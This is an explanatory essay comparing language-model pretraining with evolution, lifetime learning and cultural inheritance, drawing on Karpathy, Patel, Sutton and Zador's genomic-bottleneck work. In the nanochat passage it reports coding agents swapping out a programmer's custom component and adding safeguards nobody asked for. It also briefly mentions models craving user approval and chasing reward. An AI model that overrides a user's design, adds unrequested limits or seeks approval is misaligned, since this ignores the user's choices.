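# Language-model pretraining compared with evolution, lifetime learning and cultural inheritance

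## Pretraining and the three biological processes it is compared with

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. Developers train them in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most text, trillions of words of human writing from web pages, books and computer code. It happens before anyone gives the network a particular task.

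Researchers often compare pretraining to a biological process. Some liken it to evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to shape the brains animals are born with. Others liken it to the learning one person does in a lifetime. Still others see it as a form of cultural inheritance, in which each generation takes on the language, knowledge and skills of the one before. People who favour different comparisons tend to expect different things from the same models.

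### Pretraining step by step

In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain the procedure with the phrase "So long and thanks for all". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. The network takes in "So long and thanks for" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook's toy version has four candidates: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

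The text already contains the right answer, because the next word on the page is "all". Nobody has to label anything, and for this reason the field calls the method self-supervised. The training program then measures the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token:

loss = −log p(true next token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. If the true word had been "that", the loss would have been 2.53.

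The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that hold whatever it has learned. It first works out which direction each weight would have to move to make the loss smaller. At the output, the score behind "all" should rise in proportion to its shortfall, 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, and the scores behind the other three words should fall in proportion to their probabilities, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. An algorithm called backpropagation traces these corrections back through the layers to find each weight's share in the error, and gradient descent then moves every weight a small step. At the next position, the program supplies the true word "all", whichever word the network had ranked first, and repeats the process.

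In practice, each update averages the loss over a large batch of text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports that it pretrained the larger of its V4 models, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. Dividing the total by the maximum batch size gives at least about 350,000 updates.

Before pretraining, a language model's weights are random numbers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that models "literally start as random weights", whereas a human brain starts with its regions already connected to inputs and outputs. Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, draw the same contrast with animals, noting that wildebeests can run and spiders can weave webs from birth because their DNA wires in useful behaviour. The architecture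 that engineers choose for a network does make it favour some patterns over others from the start. But according to Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, these preferences are generic, such as a preference for smoothness, and carry no information about what a language can be.

### Post-training and in-context learning

A network fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text, but that doesn't make it good at answering questions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a usable assistant. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish instruction tuning, which uses requests paired with good responses, from preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses where people have marked one as better. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The network produces attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training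 makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained one model to reproduce the output of all the specialists.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a "midtraining" stage between the two, in which several leading coding models train on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agents' working records. All three stages still change the weights.

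In-context learning does not change the model's weights. If a user puts a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task into the prompt, the model will often do better on the next example. The examples change only the text the network receives and the temporary values it computes from that text, so the improvement disappears when the prompt is removed. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into its limit of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 models accept a million tokens.

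### Five questions for four processes

Because these processes are so different, we ask the same five questions about each: what does it pass on, through what channel, by what rule does it change, what feedback drives the change, and who receives the result?

Evolution passes on genes through reproduction. Mutation and recombination vary the genes, and natural selection makes the variants that leave more offspring more common. Each offspring inherits a body and a partly wired brain, but not anything its parents learned (researchers dispute how much wiring a genome can specify, given its small size). *Computational modelling of evolution* (2008), a review, describes the inheritance of acquired characteristics as a discredited, Lamarckian mechanism, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Learning can still affect evolution indirectly, through the Baldwin effect. When a behaviour is useful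 but hard to learn, selection may favour individuals who have more of it by instinct.

In lifetime learning, experience changes the connections between an individual's nerve cells, and the receiver is the same individual later in life. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described it to Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) as an unending stream of sensation, action and reward, in which the learner changes its actions to get more reward. This account applies to squirrels as well as people, as Sutton intends. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) puts more emphasis on the distinctive features of human learning, which is interactive and depends on constant support from other people. A language model's pretraining text, by contrast, is static.

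Cultural inheritance passes on languages, techniques, beliefs and customs through imitation, teaching and records, and not only from parent to child. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) separates vertical transmission, between generations, from horizontal transmission, between people of the same generation. Copying introduces both accidental and deliberate variation, and people keep some variants and drop others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the psychologist Michael Tomasello's comparison with a ratchet, which holds each gain in place while people work on the next. It stresses that the ratchet needs stable transmission as well as innovation. The receiver must already be able to perceive, imitate and learn.

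| | Evolution | Lifetime learning | Cultural inheritance | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it pass on? | Genes | Memories, skills, habits | Languages, knowledge, techniques, customs | Regularities of human text, stored in weights |
| Through what channel? | Reproduction | The senses and the learner's own actions | Imitation, teaching, speech, records | A fixed collection of tokens |
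| By what rule does it change? | Mutation and recombination, followed by selection | Experience strengthens or weakens connections between nerve cells | People copy with errors and deliberate changes, and keep some variants | Gradient descent adjusts the weights |
| What feedback drives the change? | Survival and number of offspring | Reward, pain, failed predictions, correction by others | Whether a practice works, and whom people choose to copy | The probability given to the true next token, at every position |
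| Who receives the result? | Offspring with a partly wired brain and none of the parents' memories | The same individual, later in life | People who can already perceive, imitate and learn | A network that began with random weights, and every copy of it |

None of the three biological processes matches pretraining in every row of the table. The tokens are cultural products, but the network starts with less structure than any newborn. Gradient descent gradually changes a single network, as learning changes a single brain, but those changes shape a whole product line at once. Copying a trained network also has no good biological counterpart. Sutton remarked to Patel that every new child has to grow up and learn about the world again, whereas a digital mind could do so once and serve as the starting point for the next.

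### Outer and inner loops

Lifetime learning takes place within evolution. Evolution slowly shapes a learner, which then learns much faster on its own. Computer scientists call the slow process the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) simulates both. An evolutionary algorithm breeds programs over many generations, and within each generation a separate learner trains on what the programs compute. This training corresponds to lifetime learning because the learner is refitted every time and never inherited. The programs' innate performance improved when they had to work without a learner, but when they had one, innate performance never caught up with performance after learning. An outer loop may therefore leave a task to the inner loop permanently, whereas the Baldwin effect would suggest that instinct takes over.

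Brown and colleagues applied these terms to language models. They describe pretraining as the outer loop, in which the model acquires a broad set of skills, and in-context learning as the inner loop, in which it uses those skills to adapt to the task in the prompt. They left open whether the model learns something new from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich designed an experiment that clearly separates the two loops. They trained a network of 300 million weights on artificial "languages", each the output of a small random program, and used a new language for every training sequence. Memorising a language therefore did not help, and the network could reduce its loss only by inferring each language from the start of the sequence. They then froze the weights and fed the network Wikipedia text in six real languages, none of which had appeared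 in its training. The loss began at eight bits per byte, the same as for blind guessing among 256 byte values, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. This experiment does not show whether pretraining on ordinary human text builds the same kind of inner learner, a question on which there is separate evidence.

*Nested Learning* (2025) treats the distinction between the loops as largely a matter of engineering. It describes pretraining as in-context learning with the entire training data as the context, and it distinguishes levels of learning by how often they update. On this view, training and use look separate only because current systems do not transfer what they learn at the fast level, in the prompt, to the slow level of the weights.

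### Turing's child machine

The comparison is older than language models. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for machines, attributed the state of an adult human mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested that programmers write a child's mind and then educate it, rather than try to write an adult's. He supposed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped that the mechanism was slight enough to program easily.

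Turing thought nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so experimenters would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this search to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected the search to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it.

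This assigns the loops differently from the GPT-3 paper. If the outer loop is engineers trying one network design after another, then pretraining belongs to the inner loop, alongside education. However, Turing's working assumption was that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. That fits today's practice badly, because models are pretrained on trillions of words, far more than any child reads.

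Turing also argued that a teacher who can communicate only by reward and punishment conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to learn a poem this way, by guessing, would be punished many times. He concluded that the machine also needed other, "unemotional" channels. Next-token prediction has such a channel, because the text supplies the right answer at every position and the network does not have to find it by trial and error.

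### What depends on the answer

If pretraining is like evolution, its need for so much data is not a serious problem, since evolution was inefficient too, and what matters is how well the trained network learns afterwards. The inner loop, in-context learning, is then the natural place to look for a shortfall, since whatever the model learns there is currently lost when the prompt ends. Amodei partly agreed with this view when he spoke to Patel. He placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. Patel replied that if models can already learn efficiently in context, it is hard to see why companies put so much work into training them on particular office programs. Amodei answered that such training, like pretraining, aims at broad generalisation and does not try to cover every skill. He also guessed that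 the whole puzzle probably does not matter.

If pretraining is like lifetime learning, its need for trillions of tokens looks like a defect. A child becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich attribute the gap to prior knowledge that the child has from evolution and the model lacks. The remedy would be to give the model a better starting point. Gu and colleagues look for one by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates artificial training data, keeping the rewrites that best prepare a small network for real text or code. Networks prepared this way needed 9 to 33 per cent fewer training steps on the real material to match the performance of networks given hand-designed artificial data. Their lead was largest early in training and very small by 20,000 steps, so the gain was mostly in speed. The networks had only 0.69 million weights,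 and the result may not hold for large ones.

If pretraining is cultural inheritance, the model has received what people wrote down, but not the bodies, aims and experience behind the writing. Further training would then have to supply practice, and perhaps aims too. People disagree about how far that training could build on the inheritance. Patel suggested to Sutton that imitating human text gives a model a good prior, a reasonable first idea of how to approach problems, which later experience can correct. Sutton rejected this, arguing that a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth, and that without a goal, a system has no standard for which response is right.

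## Karpathy's claim that pretraining is "crappy evolution" and models are ghosts

Sutton holds up the squirrel as an example for AI because it learns from its own experience, without human text. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that evolution prepares an animal's brain before the animal learns anything. AI developers can't repeat evolution, so he thinks they need a substitute. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", he wrote. But he denied that pretraining produces anything like an animal, and described developers as summoning ghosts. In May 2026, he joined the team that pretrains Claude, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

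### The zebra and the cold start

Karpathy's main example is a newborn zebra, which can run around the savannah after its mother within a few dozen minutes. Running is a hard problem of perception and muscle control, and a few dozen minutes is very little time in which to solve it by trial and error. A reinforcement learning program with random weights starts by acting at random. If the foal did the same, Karpathy notes, it wouldn't get very far. He concludes that its brain has a powerful starting configuration, which its DNA encodes and which evolution tuned. He then argues from animals to machines:

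1. A large neural network has billions of weights, and learning by reward goes badly if they start out random.
2. Setting that many weights takes a training signal with a great deal of information in it.
3. Evolution supplied such a signal for animals, but nobody is going to run evolution again.
4. Internet documents already exist in enormous numbers, and training a network to predict them puts at least loose constraints on its weights.

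Engineers call the difficulty in the first step the cold start problem. Karpathy describes pretraining as "one candidate solution" that gives the network a starting point for reinforcement learning.

Karpathy ran into this problem in his own work. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel about Universe, an early OpenAI project in which he tried to build an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent mashed keys and clicked around but rarely earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train agents to use computers by starting from a pretrained language model. This is decent evidence for the cold start argument, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because computing power and training methods have also improved a great deal since then.

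Reward gives the learner little information. A model may work on a mathematics problem for a minute and receive a single number at the end, which Karpathy compares to "sucking supervision through a straw". Turing had made much the same point about teaching a child by punishment. Pretraining doesn't have this problem, and it also turned out to be a flexible starting point. Karpathy recalled being surprised that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, needed only a little post-training to become an assistant and kept what it had learned in pretraining.

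The zebra example applies less well to people. Human babies take about a year to walk, and Karpathy said later in the interview that many animals come "pre-baked" while humans have to work things out after birth. He suggested that unpredictable environments favour this, since evolution can't build in an answer that keeps changing. He also believes that much apparent learning in animals is maturation, in which the brain develops in a predetermined way, and that could explain some of what babies do in their first year. But he didn't say how much, and developers mostly want to match human abilities, which seem to be less built-in than a zebra's.

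Karpathy also concedes to Sutton that animals have almost nothing like the method of pretraining. An animal may watch another animal do something, but nobody moves its limbs for it, whereas in pretraining the text supplies the correct output at every position. The nearest case Karpathy could think of was a parent holding a child's hand around a spoon and moving it, and he doubted that the child's brain trains on the motion even then. This difference in mechanism is real, but it doesn't refute the cold start argument, which is only that a learner needs a good starting point and that text can provide one.

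### Why a substitute for evolution need not produce an animal

The claim that pretraining stands in for evolution is compatible with the claim that its products are nothing like animals, because the first is about what pretraining is for and the second is about what it produces. An engine does for an aeroplane what flight muscles do for a bird, but nobody expects the aeroplane to resemble a bird in other ways. Karpathy uses the same comparison when he suggests that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds.

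The cold start argument gives some support to the ghost claim, because it depends on a learner's starting point making a large difference to what later training can achieve. If it does, a network that starts from human documents and an animal that starts from its genes should develop differently, at least until later training outweighs the difference. Karpathy left open whether that will happen: he thought it possible that developers could fine-tune ghosts further and further in the direction of animals, and also quite possible that the two would end up permanently different.

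In the original post, Karpathy describes a ghost as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents", with a little extra training on top. He told Patel that he uses the word because these systems are fully digital and mimic humans.

### Patel's objection

Patel doubted that pretraining does the job of evolution. He told Karpathy that a model's weights are in effect a finished brain, whereas a sperm and an egg contain only about three gigabytes of DNA, from which a brain has to grow. That is too little to specify every synapse, so Patel inferred that evolution must have produced a more compact algorithm that does the learning in each lifetime. If so, the analogy seems to break down, because pretraining fills a network with the knowledge itself.

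Karpathy conceded a lot here. A few minutes earlier he had said that evolution obviously has some way of encoding the weights of our brains in DNA. Now he said that the weights obviously aren't stored there, that some "miraculous compression" must be going on, and that the genome encodes learning algorithms which take over after birth. He also defended pretraining on practical grounds, saying that he doesn't know how to run evolution, that he wants to build useful things, and that imitating internet documents works.

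Patel then suggested that the analogy might be saved if pretraining, like evolution, also teaches a network how to learn. Karpathy answered along similar lines. He said that pretraining does two unrelated things. The network picks up facts, and it also forms "little circuits and algorithms" for solving problems and adapting to whatever is in the prompt. On this view, the circuits correspond to what evolution gives an animal, and the facts are extra baggage.

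The strength of this reply depends on how general the circuits are. If they only reproduce ways of reasoning that are common on the internet, they look like another kind of knowledge, know-how, and Patel's objection still stands. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich did produce a learner without teaching it any facts about the world, but it learned to predict text, not to solve problems.

The objection also oversimplifies evolution, which seems to pass on ready-made skills as well as ways of learning, in proportions that vary by species. A zebra foal, for example, inherits a nearly complete ability to run, not just an algorithm for learning how. The contrast with pretraining is therefore partly a matter of degree. Patel's version fits humans best, but even a zebra inherits nothing like a language model's store of facts about chemistry and the French Revolution.

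### The cognitive core

Karpathy doesn't see this store of knowledge as an advantage. "You don't need or want the knowledge", he told Patel, arguing that models rely on it too much and do badly on tasks unlike what is on the internet. He proposes removing much of it to leave what he calls a cognitive core, a model that keeps the methods of thinking and problem-solving and looks up the facts it lacks.

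Part of his case is that a bad memory can help a learner. According to Karpathy, a language model can recite a long random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. People have to find patterns because they can't store everything. Patel added that young children, the best learners we know of, later remember nothing of their first years. These observations fit the idea that memorising competes with generalising, but they don't establish it. Children differ from language models in many other ways, any of which might explain why they learn well.

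Karpathy guessed that a very good core might need only about a billion weights, when the leading models had something like a trillion. He thought that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with a model of that size, and that it would be able to identify gaps in its own knowledge. He blamed the size of current models on the poor quality of their training text. He said a random pretraining document is often junk such as stock tickers, nothing like a newspaper article, so most of a model's capacity goes to memorization. He would use capable models to filter the text, then train a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a better one.

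Patel was surprised that the number was so high. He pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion weights, was already far better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion, and he asked why the trend should stop at a billion. Karpathy allowed that the core might get a little smaller, but he said it should keep a basic curriculum and lose only the esoteric knowledge, because a model that has to look everything up can't think in its head.

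That qualification is hard to reconcile with his remark that knowledge and intelligence are unrelated products of pretraining. A good doctor's reasoning depends on knowing a lot of medicine, and it isn't clear which part of that knowledge one would delete. Neither man described an experiment that removed a model's knowledge and measured how well it could still think, so the core remains a design proposal and a forecast. If it worked, it would largely answer Patel's objection, because pretraining would then produce roughly what he says evolution produces, a compact learner that starts out knowing rather little.

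### What the ghost label predicts

Calling a model a ghost is useful only if it changes what we expect of the model. Karpathy's November 2025 post *The space of minds* compares the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Animals have to keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection has given them drives for status and reproduction and reactions such as fear and disgust, and has led social species to devote much of their mental effort to understanding one another. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text. Developers then add reinforcement learning on sets of problems, and choose between versions partly by testing which one brings more users back each day. Given these differences, we would expect models to have uneven skills, rely on what the internet contains, and lack bodily drives.

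*Uneven skills.* Karpathy argues that animals need fairly general abilities because they face many tasks at once, and failing at any of them can be fatal. A language model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" doesn't die, so nothing forces it to be generally competent. By the spring of 2026 developers had fixed the strawberry problem, and *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) gave a new example. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Leading models might advise walking because it's so close, yet models of the same period could reorganise a 100,000-line program or find unknown security flaws.

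The example is good, but it is an anecdote. Karpathy didn't say which models failed or how often, and developers can patch a well-known failure without making a model any less uneven elsewhere. People are uneven too. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) reproduced a drawing of human and artificial intelligence as two jagged shapes with spikes in different places, and he liked that it showed human intelligence as jagged too. So unevenness alone doesn't set ghosts apart from animals. Evidence that a model's strengths follow its training material would better support the distinction.

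Chess may be such a case. GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and some people took this for general progress. Karpathy thinks it was mainly because OpenAI had added a lot of chess data to the pretraining set. If he is right, the ability came from what was in the documents, as one would expect of a ghost. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the term "linear model" for the common assumption that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. Karpathy's explanation would also count against that assumption, because it means that a system can get better at chess without moving up any such scale.

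*Reliance on the internet.* In October 2025 Karpathy had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small imitation of ChatGPT from start to finish. He told Patel that coding agents had been little help. The program trains on eight processors at once and has to combine their corrections to the weights. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't need. He thought they kept misreading his unusual code because they remembered too well how people usually write such programs.

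Karpathy's experience was different two months later. He said that with the models of December 2025, large pieces of code came out fine, and he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. That weakens any strong version of the prediction, in which models would keep failing whenever a programmer wrote unusual code. But the models still couldn't simplify the code of microGPT, a single-file program that trains and runs a small language model, however often he asked.

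His explanation had also changed. He blamed the nanochat failures on the models' memories of the internet, but the microGPT failure on reinforcement learning, which he thought had never rewarded that kind of simplicity. Both projects were unusually compact programs for training language models, so one explanation might cover both failures, but only the first explanation has to do with a mind made of documents. We can't tell from Karpathy's examples which is right, and nobody seems to have tested the two against each other on 2026 models.

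*No bodily drives.* A language model has no body to feed or protect, but it's much harder to say how this should affect its behaviour. Karpathy describes a pretrained model as a shape-shifter that can imitate any region of its training text, which includes a lot of writing by frightened, angry and ambitious people. A model can therefore write like someone with drives whether or not it has any. In the same post he says that models have an "innate urge" to work out what task they are in and collect the reward, and that they crave the average user's approval. He presumably means this loosely, but it suggests that training on rewards can give a model persistent tendencies of its own, different from an animal's.

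Karpathy said in 2026 that yelling at a model makes it work neither better nor worse. This would be easy to test, but he didn't report having measured it. A network that has learned how people respond to anger might well imitate them and change its answers when someone shouts at it, so I don't think the remark follows from the ghost picture.

### Whether post-training makes ghosts more animal-like

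Karpathy's first post allowed that further training might bring ghosts closer to animals, and developers have since done much more of it. According to his review of 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks took up much of the computing power that laboratories had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size, but their reinforcement learning runs became much longer, and most of the year's progress came from these longer runs. If learning from reward were enough to make models animal-like, they should have become noticeably more so. Karpathy instead saw higher peaks of skill around mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

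Karpathy told Patel that people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for problem-solving. The method reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including any wrong turns. A person wouldn't make hundreds of attempts, as a model does, and would think afterwards about which parts had gone well. This is hard to reconcile with *Animals vs Ghosts*, published about two weeks earlier, where Karpathy treated reinforcement learning as the more correct framework. He even counted a person studying a worked solution and then solving a problem as an example of it. Whichever view is right, a long run of reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make a model more like an animal.

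Karpathy lists curiosity, fun, play against other agents and culture as ideas that developers could still borrow from animals. He also told Patel that models lack anything like sleep, when he thinks the brain works over the day's events and stores some of them in its connections. He suggested that a model could review what it had done, generate practice material from it and train on that, perhaps changing only a small set of weights for each user. In April 2026 he still described models as simulators of human text with reinforcement learning "bolted on top". He also admitted that the ghost framing was "a little philosophical" and that he wasn't sure it had direct practical power.

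Karpathy's idea of what makes a model a ghost shifted. In October 2025 he thought models differed from animals mainly in their starting point, and that later training might overcome this. In *The space of minds* he treats the objective as the most important difference, and writes that "commercial evolution" shapes language models much more than biological evolution does. If so, post-training can push a model further from animals, because companies choose the tasks and users choose which models succeed. A company that tries out several versions of a model on the public and keeps the one people return to is selecting among variants, as evolution does. Although Karpathy calls pretraining crappy evolution, it involves no such selection, because it adjusts a single network by gradient descent.

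## The genomic bottleneck and how much a genome can carry

Patel objected to Karpathy that about three gigabytes of DNA cannot list the connections in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning, and individuals must acquire knowledge during their lifetimes. He is right that the list would not fit, and three gigabytes even overstates the genome's capacity. But a genome that cannot list every connection may still carry a good deal of behaviour if it encodes that behaviour compactly.

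### Genomes, brains and models in gigabytes

DNA has four letters, so each letter can carry at most two bits of information. The human genome has about three billion letters, so it can carry at most six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel's number probably comes from storing each letter as a whole byte, which would take three gigabytes. A child gets one copy of the genome from each parent, but the two are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

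Describing every connection between neurons in a human brain would take far more information than the genome can hold. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published counts of neurons and of these connections, called synapses. A standard textbook gives the number of synapses as about 100 trillion. Storing one bit for each, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take 12,500 gigabytes, about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

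Even that assumes we already know which neurons each synapse joins. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, worked out what it would cost to record this. Picking one target out of 100 billion neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so 100 trillion synapses would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 620,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador wrote "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than his own figures give.)

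Counts of neurons and synapses are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the usual figure of 86 billion neurons, and that the true number could be between 61 and 99 billion. Estimates of the number of synapses per neuron range from 1,000 to 30,000. Even so, Nowinski's lowest estimate of the information needed to record only which neurons connect, which assumes 30 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, is nearly 190,000 times the size of the genome.

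A very small animal's genome can have enough room to specify all of its neural wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which neurons connect to which would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold 200 million bits. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, as one would expect if the genes specified each connection.

Much of the human genome probably carries no useful information. Only about 2 per cent of it codes for proteins, although cells copy at least 75 per cent of it into RNA, according to *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* (2026). ENCODE, a large project to map the genome's biochemical activity, assigned a function to 80 per cent. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) report in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* that comparisons between species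 suggest no more than about 15 per cent is functional. The two estimates use different definitions of function. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) explains that critics of ENCODE count DNA as functional only if it affects an organism's fitness, because biochemical activity can be noise. The critics' definition is more useful here because natural selection cannot preserve information in DNA whose sequence can change without affecting fitness.

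On that definition the estimates are fairly close together. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports a comparison of 240 mammals which found that evolution has constrained at least 11.6 per cent of the human genome, or 332 million letters. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) had earlier estimated 8.2 per cent, in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, instead studied variation among living people, and inferred that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9 per cent of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins. At two bits a letter, 332 million letters come to 83 megabytes, enough to hold roughly 14 million words of plain English. That DNA has to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

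| | Calculation | Size in gigabytes | Multiple of the whole genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained part of the human genome | 332 million letters × 2 bits | 0.083 | 0.11 |
| Whole human genome | 3 billion letters × 2 bits | 0.75 | 1 |
| Karpathy's proposed cognitive core | 1 billion weights × 16 bits | 2 | 2.7 |
| Language model of moderate size | 70 billion weights × 16 bits | 140 | 190 |
| Brain, strength of each synapse only | 100 trillion synapses × 1 bit | 12,500 | 17,000 |
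| Brain, target of each synapse | 100 trillion synapses × 37 bits | 460,000 | 620,000 |

A language model with 70 billion weights is much smaller than a brain's wiring diagram and much larger than a genome. The more important difference for the comparison with evolution is that every copy of the model receives all 140 gigabytes of weights exactly as training left them, while no mammal inherits its parents' synapses this way.

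### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Three years before the release of ChatGPT, Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate, rather than learned quickly by a superb algorithm. Some networks of the time had trained on ten million labelled examples. By his rough arithmetic, a child would have to ask a question every second for a year to get as many. Other researchers had concluded that children must learn mainly from unlabelled experience, by some undiscovered method. Zador doubted that this could be the full explanation, because many animals have too little time to learn that way. A colt walks within hours, and a spider can hunt from birth.

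Zador's best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and tunnel complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so they cannot have learned the design from their foster mothers. Zador also cites rats that avoid the smell of fox urine, mice that react defensively to a looming shape, and monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any.

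None of this measures how much of an animal's behaviour is innate, so the claim that most of it is remains a judgment based on examples. The claim is also more likely to hold for insects than for people. Zador calls humans an outlier because we spend so long immature and learning.

Zador thinks instinct and learning work together, though, with evolution providing what he calls a scaffold and experience filling it in. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that the machinery for making maps is innate, but what goes on the map depends on where the pup is. Similarly, people have a brain area specialised for faces but must learn whose face is whose.

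Selection should favour making as much ability innate as possible. Zador imagines two species that end up equally capable. One is born with 98 per cent of its adult performance, while the other is born with 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. This advantage can disappear if the environment changes quickly. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are.

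Zador argues that a burrow design can fit into a genome with no room for the brain's wiring because genes encode rules for growing a brain. The short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, can wire a grid of any size. Real brains also seem to repeat similar modules many times, which saves more space. Zador called the mismatch between a small genome and a complex brain the genomic bottleneck. He suggested that it might be useful, because wiring rules that have to be compact may also be more generic and work in more situations. For instance, the visual cortex and the auditory cortex have quite similar wiring.

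The deer mice support Karpathy's view that evolution passes on skills, such as the zebra's running, as well as the ability to learn them. The arithmetic supports Patel's view that evolution cannot set each of a brain's connections individually, as gradient descent sets the weights of a network. Zador gives another example of a short rule, an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. This rule is short because it leaves a search to find the connections, so it looks much more like Patel's compact learning algorithm than like a plan for wiring.

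### Growing a network from a small genome

Zador and his colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory later tested whether compact rules can encode a skill. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) uses two kinds of artificial network. A large p-network performs a task such as recognising handwritten digits. A much smaller g-network represents the genome and generates the p-network's weights.

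Each neuron in the digit-recognising p-network has a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help growing nerve cells connect to the right cells. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the connection strengths in the p-network. Because the g-network has far fewer weights than the p-network, it cannot store each connection separately and has to rely on regularities among them.

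The two networks train in alternation:

1. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task.
2. The g-network trains to reproduce the p-network's improved weights from the neurons' labels.
3. The g-network generates a fresh set of weights, which is only an approximation of the old set.
4. The p-network starts again from these weights, and the cycle repeats, 500 times in the image experiments.

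The aim is to minimise

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where G is the genome, E₀ is the p-network's error before it has done any learning of its own, H is the amount of information in the genome, and λ sets how heavily size counts against performance. In practice, the researchers chose a size for the g-network and then made the error as small as they could.

On handwritten digits, the p-network had 636,010 parameters, and ordinary training raised its accuracy from 10 per cent, which is chance, to about 98 per cent. A g-network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a p-network that scored 94 per cent before any training. A g-network with only 613 parameters produced one that scored 79 per cent. Shuffling the generated weights among the connections reduced the score to chance, so the g-network had encoded information about where the weights belonged as well as a suitable range of values.

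The harder tasks gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a network compressed 92-fold started at 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, the starting score stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

These networks had skill from the start but were no better at learning. On the photographs, a compressed network began higher up the learning curve and then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that point by training. Its very small genome transmitted the ability to tell cats from aeroplanes but did not speed up learning, whereas Patel's argument would lead one to expect the opposite.

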